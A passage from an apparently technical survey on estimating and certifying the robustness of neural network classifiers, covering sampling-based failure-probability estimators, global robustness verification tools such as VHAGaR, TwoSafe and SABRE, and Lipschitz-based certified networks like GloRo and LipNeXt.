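Random steps explore an image with thousands of pixel values slowly, because most steps don't bring the sample closer to failure. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the gradient, which also guides PGD attacks, to choose better steps. It also replaces the hard thresholds with weights. A sample with a positive margin V receives the weight e^(−βV), while a failing sample keeps a weight of 1. At β = 0, all samples count equally. As β increases, the near-failures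 dominate, and eventually only failures count. The algorithm raises β in stages, estimates the factor by which the average weight shrinks at each stage, and multiplies these factors.

The more elaborate version gives each sample a random push, then moves it like a ball rolling across a landscape shaped by the margin. A simpler version takes one gradient-guided step at a time. Both use a random acceptance rule to keep the samples from only moving downhill, which would find failures but not estimate their probability.

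On one digit image with uniform noise of radius 0.15, ten rounds of gradient-guided moves gave about the same average estimate as 500 or more rounds with Webb and colleagues' sampler. With fewer rounds, the older sampler's estimates were far too low. On a photograph classifier, ResNet18, it returned zero even with large settings, although the gradient-guided methods found a positive probability. (For the image classifiers, the true values are unknown. The reference value for the digit came from a very long run of the new method.)

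When splitting is used, an insufficiently mixed sample makes the network look safer than it is. Better moves reduce this problem but don't remove it. Tit and colleagues prove that their estimator is correct on average, but that average can combine many low estimates with a few very high ones, in which case a single run will tend to be too low. The gradient-guided versions also underestimated p(x) when they made too few moves. They require access to the network's gradients, and one setting must be tuned for each network.

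### Bounds without sampling

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) does not use sampling. It starts from the kind of straight-line relaxation described in the previous section, which proves that the margin over a particular wrong label is at least a weighted sum of the pixel changes plus a constant, μ. To prove worst-case robustness, μ must exceed the largest possible drop in the weighted sum, which occurs when every pixel changes by ε in the most harmful direction. Random noise almost never changes every pixel this way, since some changes lower the margin while others raise it.

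If the pixels change independently and symmetrically, each by at most ε, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of failure by

exp(−μ² / (2ε²W)),

where W is the sum of the squared weights. The inequality is the same as before, but it now averages over pixels instead of samples. For 784 pixels with weights of 1, the worst possible drop is 784ε. With a probability of 99.99%, the drop from random noise is less than about 120ε.

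The radius doesn't grow by the same factor, because the relaxation gets looser as the ball expands. For a two-layer digit network with 1,024 units per layer, the average certified radius rose from 0.0316 in the worst case to 0.0556 at 99.99%. For a seven-layer network that classifies small photographs, the gain was only 11%. Lowering the guarantee from 99.99% all the way to 5% raised the digit network's radius only to 0.0582, which suggests that the relaxation was the main obstacle. (The gains are hard to interpret exactly, because Weng and colleagues describe the noise as limited to the worst-case radius, where the worst-case proof already applies.)

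The 99.99% that Weng and colleagues call a confidence is a lower bound on the share of perturbations that leave the reference label ahead of one particular wrong label. Adding the failure bounds for all nine wrong digits gives a total failure probability of at most 0.09%.

The main assumption is that pixels vary independently. Weng and colleagues also treat Gaussian noise, with or without correlations between pixels, but their calculation for it is only approximate because the linear bound is guaranteed only inside the ball and the noise can push an image outside it. They choose the noise so that each pixel stays within ε 99.7% of the time, but an image with 784 independent pixels would then stay entirely inside the ball only about 12% of the time.

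### Fitting a curve to the scores

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) uses extrapolation to reduce the number of samples needed. It perturbs the input about 1,000 times and records the highest score among the wrong labels each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation determine how often a score would exceed any given threshold, even one that no sample reached.

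In Levy and Katz's example, the wrong label's scores around one image average 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the score stays below it roughly 96% of the time. The remaining 4% isn't quite p(x), because RoMA counts a changed label as a failure only if its score exceeds the threshold, on the reasoning that a system can warn its operator about low-scoring answers.

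The scores fit a normal curve directly for only 1,282 of 10,000 test photographs. For the others, RoMA applies a Box–Cox transformation, which stretches or compresses the scale of the scores, and tests again for normality. If the scores still don't fit, RoMA reports a failure. It produced a result for 90% of the images in one experiment and 82% in another, and tended to fail when the radius was very small or very large.

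Passing a test for normality means only that the sample showed no clear departure from the normal curve. It does not guarantee a sound result, although Levy and Katz argue that it does. Suppose one perturbation in 100,000 lands in an isolated pocket where a wrong label scores 0.9. A sample of 1,000 would miss the pocket 99% of the time, and the other scores would not reveal it. If no draw in that sample failed, Clopper–Pearson could bound the failure probability no lower than 0.3%, but the bound would be valid with or without the pocket.

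Levy and Perl (*Bounding the Black Box*, 2026) name the normality assumption as RoMA's main limitation. They also report that RoMA's estimates for small aircraft networks deviated from the exact failure rates by less than 1%. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method needed hours. This accuracy supports using RoMA for failure rates of a few percent, but it provides little support for much smaller rates, such as the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour that they cite for critical aircraft functions.

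RoMA can still show useful differences between kinds of input. On Levy and Katz's photographs, the average failure rate was 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks. The gRoMA measure aggregates such scores for a whole category.

### Which perturbations?

All these methods estimate p(x) for a particular distribution of perturbations, and drawing more samples can't correct a poor choice of distribution. Uniform noise is a mild test for images. Tit and colleagues cite evidence that, for an input of d numbers, random noise must be roughly √d times as large as an adversarial perturbation to change the label, or about 55 times as large for a small colour photograph with 3,072 numbers.

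Wang, Zhang and colleagues developed non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR) for cases where the distribution of perturbations is unknown. They define it as the lowest probability that the model keeps the correct label under any distribution in an allowed set. If the set includes distributions that always produce one fixed perturbation, NPPR equals worst-case robustness. How informative NPPR is therefore depends on how the set is restricted.

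One method searches within a family of noise distributions for one that harms the classifier. A small network reads the features of an image and outputs a mixture of several Gaussian distributions. The method draws coarse noise patterns from this mixture, enlarges them to the size of the image and scales them to stay within the radius. Training adjusts the small network to reduce the correct label's lead over the other labels, while the classifier stays fixed. The method then draws new noise for test images and counts how often the classifier still predicts the correct label.

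The following figures are average failure rates for three classifiers of small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), at a radius of 16 brightness levels out of 255. Each average covers only the images that the classifier labels correctly.

| Perturbation | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 2.8% | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.7% | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| Laplace noise | 4.9% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
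| Learned noise (NPPR) | 23.7% | 13.2% | 25.5% |
| Strongest attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The choice of noise changes the models' failure rates and their ranking. ResNet18 fails about half as often as ResNet50 under uniform noise, but nearly twice as often under the learned noise.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe NPPR as conservative. It is more cautious than the standard choices of noise, but the allowed set may contain a worse distribution than the one it learns, and their results show that the search can miss it. Noise that can depend on the image should be at least as harmful as noise that can't, because the first kind includes the second. For ResNet18, however, image-dependent noise caused failures 15.8% of the time and image-independent noise 26.8%. Noise that depended only on the correct label reached 35.1%, well above the 23.7% in the main comparison. The true conservative failure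 rate is therefore probably higher than any of these estimates.

### Rotation, rain and light

Many changes that affect camera images in use don't fit in a small norm ball. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees or changing its brightness can alter most of its pixels by a large amount without changing what it shows. For such changes, we can draw the angle or the brightness at random and transform the image accordingly. The sampling bounds remain valid because they depend only on whether each draw fails. However, PROVEN's independence assumption doesn't hold, since a rotation moves all the pixels together.

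In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) rotated images by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifted them by up to three pixels. They measured the share of these variants, together with the original, that received the correct label, and called an image weak if the share was below 75%. An image is therefore weak if its local failure probability, measured against the true label, exceeds a tolerance of 25%. With a tolerance this loose, 11 random variants without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 25%.

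The results differed greatly between images that the model had labelled correctly. One photograph of a bird kept its label in all the rotations shown, while another was labelled an airplane, a cat and a dog in different rotations. Weak images tended to lie near the network's decision boundaries, and the weaker an image was, the more its wrong labels varied. Zhong and colleagues therefore recognised weak images without knowing the true label by running the network on several variants of each image and checking how much the labels differed.

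They also added artificial rain and fog to road scenes for three models that predict a steering angle. Because these models output an angle rather than a label, a variant counted as correct if its predicted angle stayed within a set distance of the original. The failure probability depends on that distance and on the weather.

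## Can robustness be proved for every input at once?

Even complete local results for 10,000 test images leave almost the whole input domain unexamined, and most inputs a model receives in use will lie outside the tested balls. A global proof would cover every input. No useful classifier can satisfy the strictest form of global robustness, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label. Researchers therefore prove weaker properties, so far for fairly small networks.

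### Why the strict statement always fails

Suppose a classifier labels one image "cat" and another "dog", with pixel values between 0 and 1. Blend the first image into the second in 100 equal steps, so that no pixel changes by more than 0.01 per step. The label starts as "cat" and ends as "dog", so it must change at some step. The images just before and after that step are within 0.01 of each other but have different labels. The same argument works for a smaller radius, with more steps.

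The argument also works with balls. If every ball had a single label, any two overlapping balls would have to share a label, so every image in the chain of blends would have the same label as the first. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, conclude that such a requirement forces the network to give the same output for all inputs. Better training can't help, because the argument doesn't depend on how the network works.

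The argument needs a connected domain, in which every blend of two inputs is also a possible input. The blend halfway between a cat and a dog looks like a double exposure, which a camera would rarely produce. A proof that excluded such images would need an exact description of which images are meaningful, and such a description generally doesn't exist, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*.

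### Weaker statements that can be true

One repair is to let scores change by a set tolerance, as Katz and colleagues did in 2017. A network is usually called (ε, δ)-globally robust for an output if that output differs by at most δ between any two inputs in the domain that are within ε of each other. The blending argument still limits how small δ can be. If a score rises from 0 to 10 over the 100 steps, at least one step must raise it by 0.1 or more, so δ can't be below 0.1 when ε is 0.01.

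For classifiers, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that (ε, δ)-robustness doesn't capture the property people want, that the label stays the same. But under (ε, δ)-robustness no score can move by more than δ, so the margin between two labels can shrink by at most 2δ, and only inputs with a margin of 2δ or less can change label.

Another repair is to require a constant label only where the network is confident. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the margin between the highest score and the next. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving positive numbers that add up to 1. Its definition requires every input whose highest softmax value exceeds a threshold τ to have the same label as all inputs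 within ε of it.

That rule is violated if a confident "dog" prediction can turn into a hesitant "cat". *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* calls the rule asymmetric because the model has to be confident about only one of the two inputs. The paper's weaker, symmetric variant is violated only if the model is confident about both.

The classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 gives an input x a score of x for B and 1 − x for A, so an input at distance d from the boundary at 0.5 has a margin of 2d. At a radius of 0.01, the asymmetric rule holds for margins above 0.02, which excludes the 2% of inputs within 0.01 of the boundary. The symmetric rule holds for margins above 0.01 and excludes only 1%, because two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary are more than 0.01 apart if each is more than 0.005 from it.

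A classifier can also have an explicit option to abstain. Boetius and Leue formalise a design by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson in which an extra class means "not robust here". Two close inputs must then have the same label unless the network abstains on at least one of them. If the network abstains whenever its confidence is at or below the threshold, this requirement is the same as the symmetric rule. Boetius and Leue note as an advantage that this option allows the network to be non-robust on inputs that are pure noise.

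The remaining fix is to divide the domain so that no comparison crosses a boundary. Athavale and colleagues describe two fairness verifiers that do this by category, for example by comparing applicants only with others of the same employment status. But within a category, continuous inputs such as income must not change the label, or the blending argument applies again. Few classifiers meet this condition, and the approach misses violations between categories.

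A network can satisfy any of the confidence-based rules trivially by never reaching the confidence threshold. On the interval, this classifier's margin never exceeds 1, which corresponds to a softmax value of 73%, so a proof of its global robustness at a threshold of 90% would be correct but would cover no inputs. A threshold therefore needs to come with evidence that the network reaches it, preferably on inputs that matter.

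### Why two runs are harder than one

Global robustness has no fixed centre, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs, neither of which violates the property on its own. Computer scientists call this kind of property two-safety, because checking it means comparing two runs of the same program.

The usual way to reduce it to a property of one run is self-composition, which places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one larger network. Boetius and Leue show how to do this with ordinary network parts:

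1. A small network at the front takes an input x and a change t, each from a box of allowed values. It outputs x and x + t, moving the latter back into the domain if necessary.
2. Each of these goes through its own copy of the network being tested.
3. A small network at the end computes δ minus the largest difference between the two copies' outputs.

The original network is (ε, δ)-globally robust exactly when the combined network never outputs a negative number. An existing verifier can check this if it supports networks with branches, and Boetius and Leue name α,β-CROWN as a promising candidate. But they ran no experiments, and verifying the combined network is much harder than verifying robustness within a small ball.

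Part of the difficulty is that using two copies of the network doubles the number of ReLU units. If one copy has twenty unstable units, two copies have forty, which raises the number of possible cases from about a million to about a trillion. A larger input region also makes more units unstable. Fukuda and colleagues measured this on a network for handwritten digits, whose two copies have 2,068 ReLU units in total. An average of 17 units were unstable when an eighth of the pixels could vary, compared with 406 when all of them could.

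The other difficulty is that bounding the two copies of the network independently discards the information that their inputs are close. Tracking the difference between the two runs preserves this information.

### Following the difference through the layers

The two-unit network from the section on local proofs shows how much this helps. Its units receive a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, label A always scores 2.5, and label B scores ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). The domain is all inputs with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 2. B's score is 0 at (0, 0) and 4 at (2, 0), so the network outputs A at the first point and B at the second. We want to know how much B's score can differ between two inputs within 0.1 of each other.

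We first bound each run separately. Since a lies between 0 and 4 and b between −2 and 2, B scores between 0 and 6 in each run, so the scores could differ by as much as 6. Even the exact range of B's score, 0 to 4, only limits the difference to 4.

Now write Δ for the value in the second run minus the value in the first. Both Δx₁ and Δx₂ lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The network adds and subtracts differences in the same way as values, so

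Δa = Δx₁ + Δx₂ and Δb = Δx₁ − Δx₂,

and both lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Because a is never negative here, its unit passes Δa on unchanged. The unit for b may be active in one run and inactive in the other, but ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. Its output therefore changes by something between 0 and Δb. Adding the two limits shows that B's score changes by at most 0.4.

A straight-line relaxation tightens this bound, as it did for local proofs. For Δb between −0.2 and 0.2, the change in ReLU(b) is at most Δb/2 + 0.1. The change in B's score is then at most 1.5Δx₁ + 0.5Δx₂ + 0.1, which is at most 0.3.

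Finally, there are two cases, depending on the sign of Δb. If Δb ≥ 0, the score rises by at most Δa + Δb = 2Δx₁, which is at most 0.2. If Δb ≤ 0, it rises by at most Δa, which is also at most 0.2. Swapping the two inputs shows that the score also falls by at most 0.2. The scores for (1, 0) and (1.1, 0) differ by exactly 0.2.

| Method | Bound on the difference in B's score |
|---|---|
| Each run separately, layer by layer | 6 |
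| Each run separately, with its exact range | 4 |
| Difference followed through each layer | 0.4 |
| Straight-line relaxation of the difference | 0.3 |
| Split on the sign of the difference | 0.2 |

Since A's score is constant, every input in this domain with a margin above 0.2 keeps its label within radius 0.1, and the calculation used no test inputs.

### The largest margin that a perturbation can overturn

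Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute the confidence threshold rather than taking it as given. Their system, VHAGaR, considers the inputs whose label a given perturbation can change and searches for the one with the largest margin. Any input with a larger margin is robust to that perturbation. The perturbation can be a small change to every pixel, a rotation, a shift, a change in brightness or a black square over part of the image.

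VHAGaR describes both copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU unit in each copy has one such variable, which records whether the unit is active. A general-purpose solver then tightens a lower and an upper bound on the threshold. Any pair it finds with different labels gives a lower bound, and relaxations of the problem give an upper bound. If the solver runs out of time, the true threshold lies between the two bounds.

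VHAGaR speeds up the search in two ways. It first looks for units that must behave alike in both copies. In Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's example, the perturbation blackens one pixel of a 4-by-4 image. Three of the four units in the first layer don't receive that pixel, so they have the same value in both copies, and the solver needs three fewer variables. Before the solver starts, VHAGaR also runs an attack that adjusts up to 10,000 starting inputs to raise their margins while keeping them vulnerable. The best result gives the solver a lower bound to start from. On the networks used to test these two steps, the full system was 78.6 times as fast as the solver without either step.

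The table below gives some of the results, averaged over pairs of original and target labels, with a three-hour limit for the solver. The thresholds are percentages of the largest margin that any input, including noise, can reach. The next column gives the largest margin that any image in the dataset reaches, on the same scale.

| Network | Perturbation | Threshold | Largest margin in dataset | Minutes |
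|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 100 units | Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 4 |
| Digits, 100 units | Each pixel by up to 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% | under 1 |
| Digits, 550 units | Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 |
| Digits, 2,077 units | Each pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 5 |
| Digits, 2,077 units | Shift by 1 to 3 pixels | 99% | 42% | 4 |
| Photographs, 664 units | 9-by-9 black square in a corner | 24–25% | 43% | 7 |

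In the second row, the threshold is higher than the margin of any image in the dataset, so the proof is valid but, going by these averages, covers no real digits. The same is true for shifting a digit by up to three pixels, which a person would barely notice. In the fourth row, the proof covers the real digits that the network labels most confidently. Across all the experiments, the upper bound on the threshold was on average 90% of the largest margin in the dataset, so a typical proof covers few real images.

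These thresholds are high partly because the domain includes every arrangement of pixels. For the network in the fourth row, a search around 70,000 dataset images found changed labels only for margins up to 12%, while the true threshold is 25%. Either the search missed vulnerable digits or the worst cases don't look like digits. VHAGaR's result doesn't show which explanation is correct. The difference matters to someone who uses the network only on real digits, because worst cases that don't look like digits wouldn't affect them.

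VHAGaR can also show which mistakes are possible. When a 5-by-5 black square covers the centre of a digit, the 550-unit network can't misclassify a 5 as a 4 if the margin is above 2, but ruling out a 0 requires a margin above 13.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR with Marabou, a general verifier that they extended to search for the same threshold. VHAGaR's upper and lower bounds on the threshold were 1.9 percentage points apart on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. Many of Marabou's upper bounds were above 100%, so they ruled out no possible value.

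### From 15 units to 500

Athavale and colleagues also built their method on Marabou. Their method joins two copies of the network and replaces the softmax function, which Marabou can't handle, with straight-line pieces that provably enclose it. It can also repeat the proof at different thresholds to search for the lowest one at which the network is globally robust. They tested it on networks with at most 15 ReLU units.

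The enclosure becomes looser as the number of labels grows. *Differential Zonotopes* (June 2026) reports that the enclosure's error can reach 0.40 with five labels, on softmax values that run from 0 to 1. The older method therefore often reports pairs that don't violate the property. The newer paper's tool, TwoSafe, uses a simpler test. If a label's softmax value exceeds the confidence threshold τ, its score leads every other score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 when τ is 90%. TwoSafe checks all inputs with such a lead, which may include some that aren't confident enough but can't miss any that are.

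TwoSafe tracks the difference between the runs, as in the worked example. It describes each pair of inputs by a shared position plus a small separate shift for each run. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.1, the shared position lies between 0.05 and 0.95 and each shift is at most 0.05 in either direction, which produces exactly the allowed pairs. The more obvious choice, changing the first input by up to 0.1 to get the second, would allow values outside the domain, such as −0.1.

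If the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe divides the problem by splitting the range of the shared position in two. The two parts overlap, covering 0 to 0.55 and 0.45 to 1, so every allowed pair lies entirely within at least one of them. Cutting the domain itself at 0.5 and checking each half would miss a pair such as 0.49 and 0.51.

The researchers tested four networks at thresholds from 60% to 99%, with a limit of two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. The networks predict whether law students will pass the bar exam, sort particles at CERN, advise pilots on avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu) and recognise activities such as walking from wearable sensors.

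| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | Radius | Lowest threshold proved, asymmetric | Lowest threshold proved, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 60% | 60% |
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 90% | 80% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 70% | 60% |
| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% | 60% |
| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

Across all 20 combinations of network, radius and threshold, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property in 12, ran out of time in six and ran out of memory in two. It proved the symmetric property in 15, ran out of time in four and found a counterexample in one. The counterexample was for the activity network at a radius of 0.01, where the network gave two close inputs different labels with softmax values above 60%. That pair also violates the asymmetric property, but TwoSafe ran out of memory before it could report this. The older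 method succeeded only on the law network.

How hard a proof is depends on more than the network's size. At a radius of 0.001, each asymmetric proof for the activity network took less than three seconds, although the network has 561 inputs. The ACAS Xu network has fewer units, but its proof at 70% took nearly two hours. Its units are in six layers, and errors in the bounds build up from layer to layer. The activity network's training also penalised large weights, which is known to make some other kinds of proof easier.

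The ACAS Xu proof covers only a box within the domain, in which three of the five inputs vary by no more than 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. TwoSafe also checks whether any of a few points reaches the confidence threshold. It found such points for the other three networks but not for ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proof may not apply to any point in the box. For the activity network, the domain is the full range of every sensor, and a radius of 0.01 is 1/200 of that range. How useful the 99% threshold is depends on how often the network is that confident about real sensor readings, which the evaluation doesn't measure.

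### Splitting on the difference

SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues published in August 2026, proves (ε, δ)-robustness for one output at a time. It first runs an older tool, RaVeN, which relaxes the differences with straight lines. If the resulting bound is too loose, SABRE uses branch and bound. It chooses a ReLU unit and splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the unit's input is larger in the first run or the second. This is the split on the sign of Δb in the worked example.

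Local verifiers split on whether a single unit is active. This is often less useful when comparing two runs, because fixing a unit's state in one run leaves it open in the other. SABRE splits on the sign of the difference between the runs, but even when that sign is known, the unit may be active in one run and inactive in the other, so part of the relaxation remains. SABRE is therefore incomplete and can fail to prove a true statement, no matter how much time it has.

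The tests included 817 problems on five networks with between 305 and 9,518 units. The time limit was seven minutes for ACAS Xu, ten minutes for digits, and between 30 minutes and two hours for photographs and traffic signs. RaVeN settled 115 problems and SABRE settled another 204, leaving 498 (61%) undecided. Splitting on single units settled only 93 or 98 beyond RaVeN, depending on how the method chose the units. Splitting on differences chosen at random settled 116, so the choice of unit explains much of SABRE's success.

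On the CIFAR photographs, SABRE did worse than splitting on single units, settling 23 problems beyond those RaVeN settled, compared with 28 or 31. It fell behind at the smallest radius, one brightness level out of 256, where it settled five problems and the others settled 16 each. At three levels, SABRE led eight to four. Fukuda and colleagues explain that when two inputs are almost equal, the differences between them are already tightly bounded, so splitting on those differences gains little. The CIFAR network also has many more unstable units than the comparable networks.

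In the image tests, "global" covers only a box around one image. For digits and CIFAR photographs, no pixel in the box differs from that image by more than 12 levels out of 256. The proof covers every pair of close inputs inside the box, more than a local proof does, but a different image needs a new proof. Only the ACAS Xu problems use the operating ranges from the original benchmark as their domain, and SABRE and RaVeN together settled 109 of those 230 problems.

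### Covering the domain with cells

Another approach is to divide the domain into small cells and enlarge each cell by ε on every side. We compute the label at the cell's centre, and a local verifier then checks whether the whole enlarged cell has that label. If it does, every input in the original cell is robust at radius ε. Each check concerns one run of the model instead of two, so any of the verifiers from the section on local proofs can do it.

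Some cells will always fail, because the decision boundary passes through or near them. The result is a map of where the model is robust instead of a single yes or no. For example, we can divide the interval into 50 cells of width 0.02 and use a radius of 0.01. The two cells next to 0.5 fail and the other 48 pass, which proves robustness for 96% of the inputs. Smaller cells bring the proved share closer to the true share of 98%.

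The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing the range of each of five inputs into 50 parts gives 312.5 million cells, which would take about 36 days to check at a hundredth of a second each. A digit image has 784 pixels, and dividing each pixel's range in two gives about 10²³⁶ cells. For this reason, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen rule out covering a typical image domain with a finite set of neighbourhoods.

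Five inputs, as in the ACAS Xu networks, are still manageable if the cells are large far from the boundary and small near it. TwoSafe's repeated splitting is a version of this for pairs of inputs. Its symmetric proof for the ACAS Xu box took 168,798 splits at a threshold of 60% but only 2,838 at 99%, because fewer inputs near the boundary count at the higher threshold. None of the successful proofs for the activity network, which has 561 inputs, used any splits.

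When the verifier can't settle every cell, the cells it has proved still give a lower bound on the robust share q if we know how likely an input is to fall in each one. Their volume alone isn't enough, because nearly all the volume of an image domain consists of images that look like random noise. FairQuant, a tool that checks fairness, divides the domain in the same way and reports the proportion of parts it has verified.

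## What does a global result say about a single input?

What a global result implies about a single input depends on the kind of result. A limit on how fast the model's scores can change gives every input its own safe radius. A confidence-based proof covers only the inputs on which the model is confident enough, and an average over the input distribution may put no limit on the failure probability of a particular input.

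### From a score margin to a safe radius

Suppose a classifier has a Lipschitz constant K, with Euclidean distance used for both inputs and scores. If two inputs are a distance r apart, their score vectors are at most K·r apart.

Now take an input whose highest score leads the next by a margin m. Before the label can change, the two scores have to meet. If the higher one falls by u and the lower one rises by v, then u + v = m, and the list of scores moves by at least √(u² + v²). This is smallest when each score covers half the gap, which gives m/√2. A perturbation of size r can move the scores that far only if K·r is at least m/√2, so the label stays the same at every distance below

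r = m / (√2·K).

With a margin of 2 and K = 10, the radius is 2/(10√2), or about 0.14. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that no larger radius follows from the margin and K alone. The formula is exact for the classifier on the interval, whose scores, x and 1 − x, have K = √2. An input at distance d from the boundary has a margin of 2d, so the radius is 2d/(√2 · √2) = d.

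A large margin is evidence of robustness only if we know K. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard network with a margin of 10.2 on a small photograph. A change of about 0.07 to the photograph reduced the margin to zero. A network built to have K = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 around a photograph, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

Randomised smoothing relies on the same principle. If P is the share of noisy copies that get label A, then Φ⁻¹(P) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The noise sets this bound in advance, whatever the original network does. Φ⁻¹(P) reaches zero when P falls to one half, so dividing Φ⁻¹(P) by 1/σ gives the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(P) from the section on local proofs.

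### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

The simplest way to find a valid K is to multiply the layers' constants. The constant of a layer that computes weighted sums is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. ReLU never increases this distance, so its constant is 1.

In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, the first layer stretches distances by √2 and the second by at most √2, so the product is 2. Only B's score varies, so the margin also changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. At (0, 0) the margin is 2.5, so the safe radius is at least 2.5/2 = 1.25. It is exactly 1.25 because the scores tie at (1.25, 0). The general formula would give only 0.88 because it allows both scores to change.

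The product is usually much too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave positive inputs unchanged. The product is accurate only when the direction one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most, and the error compounds with depth. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports a product above ten million for an ordinary photograph classifier. With that K, even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of less than a millionth.

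Semidefinite programming gives a tighter bound by considering the layers together. Between any two runs, a ReLU unit's output changes in the same direction as its input and by no more. If its input changes by Δz and its output by Δv, then Δv·(Δz − Δv) can't be negative. A method that Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019 gives each unit a weight t of at least zero and looks for the smallest K that satisfies

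(change in scores)² + 2·Σ t·Δv·(Δz − Δv) ≤ K²·(change in input)²

for all possible changes. Because the sum is never negative, any such K is a valid limit. Checking the inequality amounts to checking that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalue, which semidefinite solvers can do while they search for K and the weights. The matrix grows with the number of units, so the calculation soon becomes too slow for large networks.

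Another improvement is to bound the rate of change only within a ball around the input. At (−2, 0) in the two-unit network, the margin is again 2.5, so the global constant again certifies a radius of 1.25. But within a distance of 2 from this point, the two units are never both active, so the margin changes by at most √2 per unit of distance. This local constant certifies a radius of 2.5/√2, or about 1.77, which is still below the true safe radius of about 3.2. Local constants also take more computation, because they must be recalculated for every input, while a global constant is computed only once.

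### Networks that abstain near the boundary

Leino and colleagues avoid that cost by training the network to have a small global constant. Their design, called GloRo, is the one from the previous section with an extra class for abstaining. For a chosen radius ε it works as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound on K from the layers.
2. For each input, take the second-highest score and add √2·K·ε, the most by which the margin can shrink within the ball.
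3. If the result is at least as high as the top score, abstain. Otherwise return the label, which is certified at radius ε.

With K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the margin has to exceed 1.41. Scores of 5 and 3 pass, while scores of 5 and 4 lead the network to abstain. (Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version with a separate constant for each pair of labels.)

Abstaining never counts as correct during training, so training pushes towards both larger margins and a smaller K. On CIFAR-10, the product bound fell to 15.8. A search for the steepest change found a value of 11.0, so the bound was no longer far above the true value. The network labelled 77.0% of test images correctly, and 58.4% were both correctly labelled and certified robust at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Using 11.0 as K would have raised the 58.4% to about 64%, but that wouldn't be a proof, because a search can miss the steepest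 change.

The steepest changes found near the test images averaged only 3.7, which suggests that local constants could certify more. However, Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a finite set of inputs for one classifier, some other classifier gives those inputs the same labels and certifies all of them with its global constant. The proof builds scores that grow steadily with distance from the boundary. It doesn't show that training will find such a classifier, or that the product of its layers' constants will bound the global constant tightly enough.

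Later designs make the product tighter. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it in any direction. Every such layer has a constant of exactly 1, and no layer can undo another's stretching. The table compares LipNeXt with GloRo and with BRONet, a design from 2025. The last two columns give the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each network labels correctly and certifies.

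| Network | Generated images added to training | Correct | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo (2021) | No | 77.0% | 58.4% | not reported |
| BRONet (2025) | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs with 1,000 labels, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters labelled 57.0% correctly and certified 41.2% at a radius of 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1 labelled 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4%.

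These networks are far larger than those for which verifiers have proved global robustness, but the radii are small. A distance of 0.14 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image changes each number by less than one brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255. The approach also doesn't carry over directly to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Brau and colleagues explain that a transformer's central operation, standard attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs, and they know of no transformer certified at comparable radii.

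### An underestimated constant

Since the certificate divides by K, an underestimate of K makes the radii too large. GloRo computes spectral norms with the power method, which repeatedly applies a layer's matrix to a vector until the vector points in the direction of greatest stretching. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives an invalid bound.

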